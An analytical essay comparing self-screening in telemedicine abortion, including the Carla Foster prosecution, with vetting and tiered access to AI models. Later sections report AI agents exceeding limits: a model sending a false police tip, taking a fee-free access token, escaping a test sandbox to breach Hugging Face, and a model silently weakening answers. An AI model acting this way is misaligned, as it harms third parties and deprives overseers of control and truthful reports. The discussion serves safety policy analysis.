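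Saavedra-Avendano, Schiavon and colleagues (2020), in *Early termination of pregnancy*, found more errors in 43,219 records from Mexico City's public abortion programme. Dating pregnancies from the last period wrongly placed 6.2 percent of all women under the 70-day limit and 7.1 percent over it. The researchers report that the date alone would have classified 93.8 percent correctly, but that figure ignores the women wrongly placed over the limit. Counting both kinds of error lowers it to about 87 percent. Among the women wrongly placed under the limit, the date was off by a week or less for 23 percent, and some of those discrepancies may come from the ultrasound, which has a margin of error of about four days. The date was off by more than four weeks for 30.5 percent.

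To see whether errors on this scale are tolerable, take NICE's complication rates for medication abortion again: 0.7 per 1,000 at 3 to 9 weeks and 6.1 at 10 to 12 weeks. With 6 percent of the low tier missorted, the average is

0.94 × 0.7 + 0.06 × 6.1 ≈ 1.0 per 1,000

That is roughly one extra recorded complication for every 3,000 patients. Some of these complications would have happened anyway, because a woman at 11 weeks also faces a higher risk in a clinic. A few patients who are much further along could raise the figure, but errors on this scale still add little harm.

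### Late pregnancies in the English and Welsh cohort

Aiken and colleagues report that 11 of the 29,984 patients treated under the hybrid model (0.04 percent) turned out to be more than 10 weeks pregnant. All 11 completed the abortion at home without further medical complications.

This is a hundredth of the American rate, and better memories can't explain a gap that large. The British patients were six weeks pregnant on average, so most could have misdated their pregnancies by three weeks and still been under the limit. More than a third had a scan at a clinic. The 11 cases are also only those that a patient or a hospital reported afterwards. Someone who was really 11 weeks pregnant and had an uneventful abortion at home might never have found out. The figure is therefore a minimum count of misdated pregnancies, and it is better evidence that misdating rarely caused problems than that it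 rarely happened.

### Screening for ectopic pregnancy without a scan

A patient can work out how many weeks pregnant she is, but this doesn't show whether the pregnancy is ectopic, so without a scan clinicians rely on her symptoms and history. *No-Test Screening Protocols May Disproportionately Exclude Structurally Oppressed Communities* (Biggs, Ralph and colleagues, 2025) describes a published protocol that sends a patient for tests if she has had significant pelvic pain or unusual bleeding in the past week, has ever had an ectopic pregnancy or surgery on her fallopian tubes, or has an intrauterine device in place. The British services similarly scanned patients only when something suggested a need. Screening also continues after treatment, because very little bleeding after misoprostol can mean that the pregnancy is not in the uterus.

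Pain alone is a poor screen for ectopic pregnancy. *Accuracy of survey-based assessment of eligibility for medication abortion* (2025) compared 1,386 US patients' own reports with clinicians' assessments, which used ultrasound and other tests. Clinicians were concerned about a possible ectopic pregnancy in 12 patients, only 5 of whom had reported pain. Twelve cases are too few to give a precise rate, but screening for pain clearly misses some patients. It also flags many unnecessarily. Of the 713 patients whom Biggs and colleagues found that the protocol would wrongly exclude, 489 had reported pain or were unsure.

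Aiken and colleagues point out that routine scans of women without symptoms produce many false positives when ectopic pregnancy is rare. In their cohort, ectopic pregnancy affected about 1 patient in 600.

Over the whole questionnaire, 24 patients (1.7 percent) judged themselves eligible when the clinician disagreed, while 672 (48.5 percent) wrongly judged themselves ineligible. In practice, a clinician would ask follow-up questions and find that many of the 672 were eligible. But those questions are a form of supervision, so these results support remote assessment more strongly than unassisted self-assessment. Caution also has drawbacks for patients. Biggs and colleagues found that the protocol excluded 87 percent of those aged 15 to 19, compared with 72 percent overall, and they warn that some people who have to travel for tests may go without care.

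### The prosecution of Carla Foster

In May 2020, a few weeks after telemedicine began in England, Carla Foster phoned the British Pregnancy Advisory Service (BPAS), one of the main abortion providers. A nurse told her that pills by post were only for pregnancies under 10 weeks. Foster knowingly gave false answers, and the nurse calculated that she was 7 weeks and 4 days pregnant. BPAS posted the medicines and she took them. Her daughter was stillborn, and a post-mortem put the pregnancy at 32 to 34 weeks. Foster's internet searches suggest she believed she was about 28 weeks pregnant.

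Carla Foster pleaded guilty under an 1861 Act to unlawfully ending her own pregnancy. In *The King v. Carla Foster*, the trial judge, Pepperall (2023), sentenced her to 28 months in prison. The Court of Appeal reduced this to a suspended sentence of 14 months. Sharp (2023), one of the three appeal judges, later set out the court's reasons in *R v Foster*.

The case shows that a service that relies on the patient's word can be wrong about the length of a pregnancy by nearly six months. A scan would have revealed the error at once. The emergency backup also failed at first. When paramedics came to Foster's home, she told them a false story about an earlier miscarriage, and after a quick examination they left, believing she wasn't pregnant. She gave birth later that day.

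It is less clear that a compulsory clinic visit would have prevented the abortion. Foster had already ordered pills from another online source, and they arrived after the ones from BPAS. But Sharp notes that before the pandemic a clinic would have seen someone in Foster's position and discussed the decision with her, and that this support was missing during the lockdown.

### How rare such cases are

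Nobody has a good count of this offence, which Pepperall called "very rare". Ellie Reeves, the Solicitor General, told Parliament in March 2026 that prosecutors hold no figures on the illegal use of abortion medicines. According to The Independent's *UK faces sharp rise in abortion convictions*, police in England and Wales recorded 18 illegal-abortion crimes in 2020 and 29 in 2022. EachOther's *Why is the UK witnessing a rise of trials surrounding abortion* gives 214,256 legal abortions for 2021, so the 2022 figure is about 1 crime for every 7,400 legal abortions. The crime category is broad, and some cases may concern men who forced a partner to have an abortion.

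Investigations have become more common. The Week's *The rise in illegal pregnancy termination investigations* reports that the provider MSI knew of up to 60 criminal inquiries since 2018 and almost none before. Today's Family Lawyer's *Rising prosecutions highlight concerns over abortion laws in the UK* counted five reported prosecutions in a single year, compared with three in the previous 160 years. The increase could reflect more offences, more willingness to call the police, or both.

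These figures leave out undetected cases. Sharp doubted that Foster would have been prosecuted if she hadn't confessed to hospital staff and the police. Known cases of deliberate misstatement are very rare compared with the number of abortions, but the true number of cases could be several times higher.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has since changed the law. It received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026 and, according to BPAS (2026), which had campaigned for the change, takes women in England and Wales out of the criminal law on abortion. SPUC, which campaigns against abortion, reports in *Decriminalisation of abortion* (2026) that the House of Lords also rejected a return to compulsory in-person appointments, by 191 votes to 119.

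Removing the penalty takes away one reason not to lie to the prescriber. It may also make women more honest with a hospital when something goes wrong. In Foster's case, the leaders of several medical bodies wrote to the court that prison might discourage other women late in pregnancy from seeking care or speaking openly. Pepperall thought they should have lobbied Parliament instead. Honest mistakes also carried a legal risk under the old law. The legal scholar Romanis (2023), in a commentary also titled *R v Foster*, argued that telemedicine had made such mistakes more likely.

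### Why most patients have reason to be honest

A woman who is eight weeks pregnant gains nothing by misstating her dates. A woman at 11 weeks could avoid a clinic visit by claiming to be at nine, but the treatment would be more likely to fail, and she would be the one bleeding at home. If she tells the truth, she can still have an abortion, with more supervision.

Foster, by contrast, was past 24 weeks, the general legal limit. If she had told the truth, she would have been refused the abortion, and she was willing to accept the medical risk. Whether people report honestly therefore depends on what the system offers those who give the disqualifying answer. Their answers are more reliable when they would lose only some convenience than when they would lose the whole service.

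This argument covers only the patient's own medical risk. If the fetus is a person, Foster's case resembles AI misuse more than an ordinary dating error does.

A person who wants to use an AI model for an attack has good reason to pose as a defender, because an honest application would be rejected and the damage from the attack falls on the owner of the target system. Developers therefore can't sort users by asking them, as a telemedicine service does, and have to look for evidence that a dishonest applicant would struggle to produce. Premise 2 fails for AI in this respect, because vetting has to replace self-assessment and is itself a form of supervision.

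### What developers check

Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI was relying less on restricting what its models do and more on verifying who uses them. Users who passed stronger verification would get access to more powerful capabilities. OpenAI had found that restrictions meant to prevent harm slowed down people working in good faith. The table uses Anthropic's requirements as its example.

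| Check | What the applicant provides | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Government photo ID, sometimes a live selfie | A real, named person is applying | What that person intends |
| Organisation | Legal name, address, registration number | The organisation legally exists | Whether everyone with access is honest |
| Stated use | Description of the work, with public evidence | The applicant's past work fits the request | What the applicant will do next |
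| Account security | A statement that the required controls are in place | The applicant has made a commitment that the developer can enforce | Whether the statement is true, or the applicant well-intentioned |
| Monitoring | Consent to data retention | What the account does on the developer's service | What happens to the output elsewhere |

The first four checks happen before the developer grants access, and none of them shows what an applicant intends. But a named person with a registered company and a public record has more to lose, and is easier to trace, than someone using an anonymous account. Account security instead makes it harder for an outsider to take over an honest user's access.

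Anthropic gives more weight to evidence it can confirm itself. It asks for links to public registries or certification directories, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. It relies on an outside company, Persona, to check Claude users' identities and hold their ID images and selfies, according to PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks*.

van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, describes applying as an individual in September 2026, shortly before Anthropic introduced its three tiers. He runs a technical blog and reports security flaws to the owners of the systems. A classifier had interrupted one of his sessions, although he says he wasn't planning anything offensive. He showed his ID, filled in a form about his work, and offered his blog and public profiles as evidence for Anthropic's staff to review. Someone just as honest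 who had started in security last month would have had far less to show. Checks based on reputation will tend to make their mistakes at the expense of newcomers.

People can evade any of these checks, and a developer should assume that some applicants will try. Approved users can still be wrongly restricted, and Anthropic tells them to expect some refusals and blocks on permitted work while it tries to reduce false positives.

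It is harder to measure how often such checks go wrong than how well people date a pregnancy. Ralph and colleagues could compare every answer with a scan, but no equivalent test exists for an applicant's intentions. A developer that refuses an honest applicant will probably never learn of the mistake, and one that approves an attacker will learn of it only if the attack is discovered.

### A base-rate example

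Even a very good check refuses many honest people when attackers are rare. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 1 applicant in 1,000 is malicious and that the check is 95 percent accurate in both directions: it refuses 95 percent of malicious applicants and approves 95 percent of legitimate ones. For 100,000 applicants, the results are

| | Malicious | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 99,900 |
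| Refused | 95 | 4,995 |
| Approved | 5 | 94,905 |

The developer turns away about 53 legitimate users for every malicious one it stops (4,995 / 95), so a refusal is very weak evidence that a user is malicious.

In general, if p is the malicious share of applicants, s the share of malicious applicants the check stops, and f the share of legitimate applicants it wrongly refuses, then

legitimate refusals per malicious applicant stopped = (1 − p) × f / (p × s)

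The result depends heavily on p, the share of applicants who are malicious, which nobody knows. The same check refuses about 5 legitimate users for each malicious one if 1 applicant in 100 is malicious, and about 526 if 1 in 10,000 is.

A crude screen can be workable when the thing it looks for is common. The US abortion questionnaire was far less accurate than the imaginary check, since it wrongly excluded 62 percent of eligible patients. But because 22 percent of the patients were ineligible, it excluded only 2.4 eligible patients for each ineligible one it caught (672 / 282).

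If refused applicants received a second review that was also 95 percent accurate, and its errors were independent of the first check's, about 250 legitimate applicants would be refused instead of 4,995, but about 10 malicious applicants would get through instead of 5. Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because a newcomer with no public record may fail both reviews for the same reason.

### Whether the errors are tolerable

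In the invented example, 5 of the 94,910 approved users are malicious, or about 1 in 19,000. That rate is more than a thousand times lower than the 6 percent of American patients whom the last-period date wrongly put in the low tier. It could still be less tolerable, because a misdated patient is typically a week or two over a line where risk rises gradually, while an attacker with access to a model's strongest hacking abilities could do enormous damage. If one attacker does 19,000 times as much harm as the average legitimate user, those 5 approvals double the average harm in the tier.

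Refusing an honest applicant can also do harm, since a security researcher who can't get the less restricted model may fail to fix a flaw that an attacker later finds.

The vetting in this example lowers the malicious share from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 19,000, a factor of 19. By the earlier estimate from OpenAI's completion rates, vetting would have to lower it by a factor of about 63 for Daybreak Red to be no more harmful per request than general access. If the malicious share of requests matches the malicious share of users, a check that still approved 95 percent of legitimate applicants would have to stop roughly 98.5 percent of malicious ones to achieve that.

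Monitoring has to make up for any shortfall in the entry checks. Its advantage over them is that it is based on what the user actually does, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees a violation. But by then the model may already have answered. A telemedicine service that discovers a late pregnancy after posting the pills can still send the patient to hospital, whereas a developer that closes an attacker's account can't take back an exploit the model has written.

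## What is known about outcomes under general access to AI models

The English and Welsh cohort could test premise 3 because the abortion providers knew how many patients they had treated with and without a clinic visit. The equivalent test for AI would compare general access with the same access plus vetting or human review. It would have to cover deliberate misuse, harm from safeguards that turn away people with good reasons, and model actions that nobody requested.

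### AI-assisted attacks since September 2026

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency had seen attackers using agentic frameworks, programs that let an AI model carry out a long series of steps by itself. These frameworks were designed for authorised penetration testing. Artex, the framework attracting most attention, was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October.

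The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses attackers exploited or in what the tools could do. Attacks have become faster, cheaper and more thorough, but they are also noisy, so they are easy to detect for now. The agency believes ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

That advice is encouraging for anyone running a network, but premise 3 is about what actually happens, even when victims could have prevented it. A company may have left an old access key exposed for years without consequences. If an attacker's software now finds the key in minutes, the company suffers real harm, even if it could easily have removed the key.

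The rise in attacks is also recent. In September, Martin wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. His November account gives no figures for the increase, so its size is unclear.

### Open models and resold access

The NCSC attributes the low cost of these attacks largely to hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Open models and resellers both let attackers bypass the tiers. Nobody screens requests to an open-weight model running on an attacker's own computer. When access is resold, requests come through the reseller's account, so the developer may never learn who made them.

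It would therefore be a mistake to count all these attacks as results of general access. Let A be the number of AI-assisted attacks, h the share that use a developer's hosted model under general access (resold or not), and d the share of those that would have gone just as well with an open model. If vetting kept every attacker off the hosted models, it would prevent

A × h × (1 − d)

attacks. If h were 40 percent and d were 75 percent, vetting would prevent 10 percent of them. I.e., nine in ten would still happen, even with perfect vetting. Both inputs are invented, and the NCSC's findings as Martin reports them don't allow an estimate of either.

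The value of d is probably rising. Lawfare describes an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released about two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5. Kimi was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks but weaker at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* reports a warning from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, that open models could soon have cyber capabilities similar to those of Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber. However, the UK Government, which ran hackathons using frontier models to look for flaws in its own code, cautions that a high benchmark score does not necessarily mean a model will help find and fix real vulnerabilities. Attackers using high-scoring models could have the same difficulty finding vulnerabilities in real systems.

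If d is high, premise 3 could be true because attackers would do the same damage either way, making outcomes under general access no worse than under vetting. A defender of open access could fairly use this against a vetting requirement, but it wouldn't show that the low tier is safe.

### Misuse reports from the developers

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. The people involved used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, of illicit distillation, involved a Fable or Mythos-class model.

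This is mildly reassuring about Fable's safeguards. But Fable 5 came out in June, so it was available for less than a third of the period, and someone who can get past the classifiers may also escape the investigators. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they aren't typical, so we can't estimate from them how common misuse is. Anthropic also sees only what happens on its own models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that sophisticated attackers may choose other models to avoid being watched, in which case Anthropic's data understates what the most capable attackers are doing.

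Anthropic also tries to measure "uplift", meaning how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, by considering the speed, scale and depth of each operation. This is the right quantity to measure, but case studies are a weak way to estimate it because the records show what a person did with Claude, and an analyst has to guess what that person would have managed alone. A controlled experiment could give people of similar skill the same task, some with the model and some without. Even that would measure only what they can do, not how many of them would ever attack anyone.

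Mishcon de Reya reads Anthropic's evidence as consistent with a large effect, in which unskilled attackers operate at the technical level of far more capable ones. I think this is compatible with the NCSC's view that the tools offer nothing new, because the number of people able to use a technique can grow even if the technique is old.

OpenAI's reports suggest that a model may be only a small part of an influence operation. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) describes accounts that promoted a fake expert institute, whose index presented Russia favourably. The campaign appears to have reached relatively small audiences. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two more operations, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian operatives had set up a fake research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to forge leaked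 documents. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of what the centre published appeared to be original research by local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russia, so attributing the whole operation to ChatGPT would greatly overstate the model's contribution.

### Refusals and the Hugging Face intrusion

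Many cyber defenders have experienced high refusal rates across frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, which gives no figure.

The best-documented case is an intrusion in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an autonomous system of AI agents got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Staff wanted an AI model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct what had happened. They first tried frontier models from commercial providers, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands.

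The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and finished in hours what would usually take days. It ran the model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. The refusals seem to have done Hugging Face fairly little harm because it had the hardware and staff to work around them. A smaller company might have lost days while the intruder was still inside. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a suitable model ready in advance, and adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

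It is unclear whether the Hugging Face incident counts for or against premise 3. In the English abortion service, the clinic visit caused delay, and removing it shortened the wait. At Hugging Face, the delay came from filters that could not distinguish a responder from an attacker, and vetting can help with that. *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Alex Goller of the security company Illumio, who thinks OpenAI's Daybreak Blue tier solves the problem that Hugging Face had. If Goller is right, the incident is evidence that some people in the low tier would do better with supervision.

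But the vetting would have to happen in advance. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for its Defense tier within two days, and even that would have taken the whole weekend. Blue might not have been enough either, given the model's own refusals.

Measuring how much safeguards hinder legitimate security work would require knowing the share of legitimate security requests they refuse. Developers tend to publish figures as a share of all traffic, which makes the problem look smaller than it is for the people affected. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it estimated that a restriction on certain AI-development requests would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, Fortune (2026) reported. If the people doing that kind of work sent 0.3 percent of all traffic (a hypothetical figure), the restriction would affect a tenth of their requests. Fable was designed to weaken its answers to these requests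 without telling users, so they might not have known, and a survey about refusals would have missed the restriction.

### Unintended actions by the model

An AI agent can harm a stranger even when its user has asked for something harmless. Medication abortion has no real counterpart to this risk, because a pill's side effects happen to the person who takes it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four types of behaviour:

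- exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a token or fee to reach data
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool that fetches web pages

All of these cases came from Anthropic's own evaluations and internal use, not from customers' use. Anthropic considers their real-world impact minimal, and it notified the US government agencies whose websites were involved.

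Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had assigned Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, the model submitted a tip through a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms in general.

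The tip never reached the police, who later found it in the site's records, marked as spam. Anthropic noticed the incident only on 28 September and told the police in early October, and the department called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Anthropic believes the model was producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. That may well be true, but a detective who received the tip could not have known it.

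In a less dramatic case, closer to ordinary use, an Anthropic researcher was working on a statistics project with Mythos 5 and needed data from a state agency. The model took an access token from the agency's public dashboard and used it to query the database without paying the fee. According to Anthropic, in most of the disclosed cases, as in this one, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

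Vetting the user would not have helped, because the researcher was a trusted employee with a legitimate project. Human review of the model's actions before they took effect might have caught the problem. For unintended actions, then, premise 3 has to be tested against human review of the use, since comparing vetted and unvetted users would be mostly uninformative. Capability thresholds don't help much either, since a small model sent the false tip.

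Developers other than Anthropic have had similar incidents. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had also interacted with several government sites in unexpected ways, and that the company was reviewing the agents' internet use during training and evaluation. Martin's September article also names Google and Meta among the developers whose models reached real systems during security tests over the summer. Most of these models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

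OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own models, which had escaped from an isolated test environment while trying to solve a cybersecurity evaluation. An internal research model carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards for the test, and it concludes that its production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. When Hugging Face published its account in July, it did not know which model was responsible, so anyone compiling statistics that week could reasonably have recorded the attack as deliberate misuse by an outside attacker.

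### How much the denominator matters

Anthropic has published something close to a rate for the most serious unintended actions. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents in a search of about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that this search missed. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further cases as severe.

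According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately enabled and the cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

| What the denominator includes | Size | Events | Rate |
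|---|---|---|---|
| All transcripts in Anthropic's widest search | 481 million | 4 | 1 in 120 million |
| Those with signs of internet access | 9.2 million | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| Cyber evaluations in the first search | 141,000 | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| UK AISI runs with Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 1 in 5 |

The highest rate is about 25 million times the lowest. Part of this comes from counting different events, since AISI's nine runs included any unsanctioned action with real effects and Anthropic was looking for break-ins. But most transcripts in the widest search probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything. Including them is a bit like adding people who never took the pills to a study of complications. The AISI rate has the opposite problem, because few customers ask a model to hack a network with its safeguards off. (With only 43 runs, it is also imprecise. The 95 percent confidence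 interval runs from about 11 to 35 percent.)

None of these figures is an estimate of how often a customer's agent does something it shouldn't. Customers normally have the safeguards on, which should make the rate lower. But they also give models a far wider variety of tasks and may not keep logs or read them, so more could go unnoticed.

Public incident databases don't solve this. The OECD's incident monitor records individual events and labels each as an incident or a hazard, so at best it provides the numerator of an incident rate. Its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) lists three affected organisations because Anthropic had not yet announced the fourth case.

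### The AI record beside a medical cohort

| | English and Welsh abortion cohort | General access to AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Count of uses | 52,142 abortions | Scattered shares of traffic, and counts of test transcripts |
| Adverse event | Defined list, including transfusion and major surgery | Differs from one report to the next |
| Comparison group | Patients assessed in person | None in the reports above |
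| Follow-up | Providers' records, with some complications probably missing | Depends on someone noticing the harm and tracing the model |

The cohort had real weaknesses, but it did provide a comparison. No such comparison exists for general access to AI models. A list of incidents, long or short, cannot settle whether premise 3 is true, because it does not show whether vetting would have prevented them.

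Comparing Anthropic's verified users with Fable users would not isolate the effect of supervision. Telemedicine and clinic patients took the same medicines, but verified users get a model with fewer blocks, and they include people whose job is to attack systems with permission. If verified users caused more harm than Fable users, the missing blocks could be responsible. If they caused less, it could be because they were more trustworthy to begin with.

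Follow-up is also harder for AI than for medication abortion. A patient with a haemorrhage usually knows what she took, but the owner of a hacked server may never find out whether the attacker used AI, let alone which model. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip, even though it happened in the company's own tests and the company had the records. Aiken and colleagues extracted their data six weeks after the study period, and an AI study on that schedule could have missed the tip. Anthropic keeps traffic from customers' Fable sessions for 30 days, so a session discovered after 72 days would fall outside that period.

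### What a test of premise 3 would need

The cleanest study would randomly require vetting or human review for some users of a model, while keeping the model's other safeguards the same for everyone. Researchers would define serious harm in advance and count it in both groups, including harm to users and to other people. They would also count legitimate requests that went unanswered, because otherwise a safeguard that refused every request would appear to work perfectly.

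Suppose a fraction r of users cause serious harm and the researchers learn about a fraction c of those cases. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the harm, each group would need about

n ≈ 23.5 / (c × r)

users. This is the same calculation that gave nearly 80,000 patients per group for a trial of the mifepristone agreement form. If one user in a million causes serious harm and every case comes to light, each group needs 23.5 million people, which might be feasible for the largest developers. If only one case in ten comes to light, the number rises to 235 million. Medical researchers struggle to recruit enough patients to study rare events. An AI developer could have plenty of users and still fail because it doesn't hear about the outcomes. To improve c, victims and incident responders would need a routine way of sending evidence to developers, who would need to keep their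 records long enough to match it.

Attackers would also undermine the randomisation. Someone assigned to the vetted group could open another account, buy resold access or switch to an open model. Assigning whole countries to one rule or the other would make switching harder, but attacks cross borders. A developer could instead change the rule for everyone on a known date, as the British authorities did in 2020. But AI-assisted attacks have been rising since September, so it would be hard to separate the rule's effect from everything else that is changing at the same time. EPPC's analysis of the US rule change has the same weakness.

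I would start with unintended actions, which are much easier to study. A developer could randomly select agent sessions in which a person must approve any form submission or use of a credential, and then compare the logs of those sessions with the rest. Users have no reason to evade the assignment, and the logs record the model's actions whether or not a victim complains. If one session in 1,000 included an unsanctioned action, about 47,000 sessions in each group would be enough to detect a halving of that rate.

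Wrongful refusals can also be estimated. A developer could take a random sample of blocked security requests, offer the senders a quick identity and background check, and count how many are defenders. Some people would decline the check, and not all of them would be attackers, so the result would be a range. Even a rough range would be more useful than reporting "high refusal rates".

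## Who bears the harm, and whether small risks add up

Even a trial large enough to test premise 3 could miss a very rare harm, so the argument also depends on premise 4, that the remaining harm is treatable and falls mainly on the person who accepted it. This is mostly true of the medical complications of early abortion, but it is true of only some uses of AI and far from true of others.

### Consent and treatable complications

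US rules make the patient's acceptance of the risk explicit. The FDA's *Questions and Answers on Mifepristone for Medical Termination of Pregnancy* says that prescribers must fully explain the risks before prescribing the drug. In GenBioPro's *Patient Agreement Form* (2023), the patient declares that she has decided to end her pregnancy. The form lists heavy bleeding and infection as risks and says the treatment fails for about 2 to 7 in 100 women. These rules may change, because a US judge found the restrictions on the drug unlawful in July 2026 and ordered the FDA to reconsider them (Gulf News, *US court rules abortion pill restrictions 'unlawful'*, 2026).

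Consent matters, even though it doesn't make a haemorrhage less likely, because the patient both receives the benefit and runs the risk. She also knows things a regulator doesn't, such as what a clinic visit would cost her and how far she lives from a hospital.

Complications also tend to appear soon. The form lists fever, heavy bleeding and severe pain as symptoms to watch for in the days after treatment, and calls for follow-up after one to two weeks. *Analysis of Complications and Management After Self-Administration of Medical Termination of Pregnancy* describes patients who went to hospital after taking the pills on their own. Of them, 42 percent arrived within one to five days and 5 percent after more than a month. Because the study includes only people who sought hospital care, it shows when complications appeared but not how common they are.

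Upadhyay, Koenig and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness and safety of telehealth medication abortion in the USA*, followed 6,034 abortions and estimated that 0.25 percent led to a serious adverse event. They knew the outcome of only 74 percent, and among those the rate was 0.34 percent. Of the ten patients who stayed in hospital overnight, seven had an aspiration, one had surgery for a ruptured ectopic pregnancy, one received intravenous antibiotics, and one had unspecified treatment for a uterine infection.

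Treatment works only if the patient can get it in time. *Outcomes and Safety of History-Based Screening for Medication Abortion* describes a patient who contacted her clinic about pelvic cramping nine days after taking mifepristone. She had an ectopic pregnancy, and a hospital admitted her that day. She could have died without a clinic to call and a hospital within reach, which is why WHO makes referral a condition of self-management.

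Some harm is permanent, such as the loss of a fallopian tube in surgery for an ectopic pregnancy. The FDA received 36 reports of deaths among mifepristone patients from the drug's approval in 2000 to the end of 2024, including two from ectopic pregnancy and several from sepsis. Other treatments, existing illnesses and gaps in the records prevent the agency from saying with certainty that the drug caused these deaths. The worst medical outcome of one treatment, though, is the death of one patient, who had accepted a risk.

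Consent can also be missing altogether. Rose (2026), in *FDA Must Quit Delaying and Stop Mail-Order Abortions Now*, describes a husband who repeatedly slipped an abortion drug into his pregnant wife's drinks. She became violently ill, and her daughter was born ten weeks early but survived. Rose, who opposes abortion, cites the case to argue against supply by mail. One case can't show how common this is, and studies of willing patients would not detect it. But it is an exception to premise 4, and a face-to-face visit would at least confirm that the person collecting the pills is pregnant and wants them.

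### The moral-status objection

Safety studies count only what happens to the patient. Upadhyay and colleagues record a complete abortion as a success, but someone who gives the fetus full moral status will regard each success as a death. To that person, calling the harm "self-regarding" leaves out its main victim, and better follow-up or larger samples would not change that. *Who counts as a human being?*, a Washington Examiner piece by an opponent of abortion, disputes the drug's safety but also criticizes policy debates for treating women's health "as a proxy for the deeper question".

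The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Abortion* describes the best-known argument against abortion, which is that the fetus is a person, every person has a right to life, and killing someone with that right is wrong. Critics reply that "person" has two meanings here. A fetus is clearly a person if the word means a human being, but it is much less clear that every human being, however early in development, has the full moral status that carries a right to life.

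Don Marquis tries to avoid this problem with an argument from loss. He argues that killing an adult is wrong because it takes away a valuable future. Abortion takes such a future from the fetus, so he concludes that it is also wrong unless something justifies it.

If Marquis is right, the loss to the fetus is about as great at 6 weeks as at 16. Gestational age could still be used to sort patients by medical risk, but the harm that matters most to Marquis would hardly vary with it.

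### Replies to the objection

In her reply, Judith Jarvis Thomson grants that the fetus has a right to life. She imagines that you wake up connected to a violinist who will die unless he uses your kidneys for nine months. She argues that you may disconnect yourself, because his right to life gives him no right to your body. Her argument defends abortion but not premise 4 as worded, because she grants that abortion harms someone other than the patient.

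One objection to Thomson is that the violinist case resembles only pregnancy after rape, because kidnappers connected you to him against your will. Her defenders think you may still disconnect yourself even if you knew about the kidnappers, hired bodyguards and went about your life anyway. Other critics argue that the violinist dies of his disease, whereas abortion kills the embryo. David Boonin and Jeff McMahan answer that some abortion methods only disconnect the embryo and let it die. *Abortion Pills* rejects that answer and classifies even removing the fetus through an incision in the uterus as killing. *Abortion Bans and Cruelty* argues that what the doctrine of double effect permits helps to justify abortion even if the fetus is a person. The doctrine treats intending a death differently from merely foreseeing one.

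On one view of self-defence, a woman may defend herself against an innocent threat, but a third party may not take sides. Applied to abortion, this would allow her to end her own pregnancy but make it wrong for a doctor to help. Self-management would then be easier to justify than supervised care, the reverse of the usual medical ranking. Jane English answers that a doctor can act as the woman's agent.

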